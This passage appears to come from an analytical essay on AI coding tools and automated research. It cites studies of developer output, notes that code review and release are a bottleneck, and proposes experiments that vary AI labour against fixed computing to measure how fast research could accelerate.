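Some evidence suggests that the tools are simply new. In the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept rising with experience. By one of their estimates, developers were submitting 1.5 times as many after three months and twice as many after nine. The gain was also larger in recent code (about 44%) than in old code (12%). Among the GitHub developers, each generation of tools added to the increase in commits, from 40% with autocomplete to 180% with autonomous agents.

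The same GitHub data show a bottleneck between writing code and releasing it, which better tools have only partly relieved. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%. Agents that work alongside the programmer raised lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%.

However, the bottleneck in these studies is the people who check, combine and release what the AI has written, not a shortage of chips for experiments. That bottleneck could disappear if AI learned to do the checking reliably, and the software company had already handed much of its review to machines within a few months. Low figures for releases are therefore good evidence that faster code-writing does little by itself in 2026, but they provide almost no evidence about a laboratory in which AI does every job and only the experiments take time.

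Cunningham and colleagues suggest testing that directly by randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and computing. A cheaper version would ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. But a doubling is too small to tell the main possibilities apart. In the two-input formula with equal weights, twice as much thought speeds up progress by a factor of 1.33 if the ceiling is 2, by 1.40 if the ceiling is 32, and by 1.41 if the elasticity is 1 and there is no ceiling, and no manager could distinguish the last two. With a hundred times as much thought and the same computing, the three factors would be about 2, 6 and 10. A laboratory could not hire a hundred times as many people for an experiment, but it could give one small team a hundred times its usual allowance of AI labour, hold its experimental computing fixed,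 and see how much sooner it finished.
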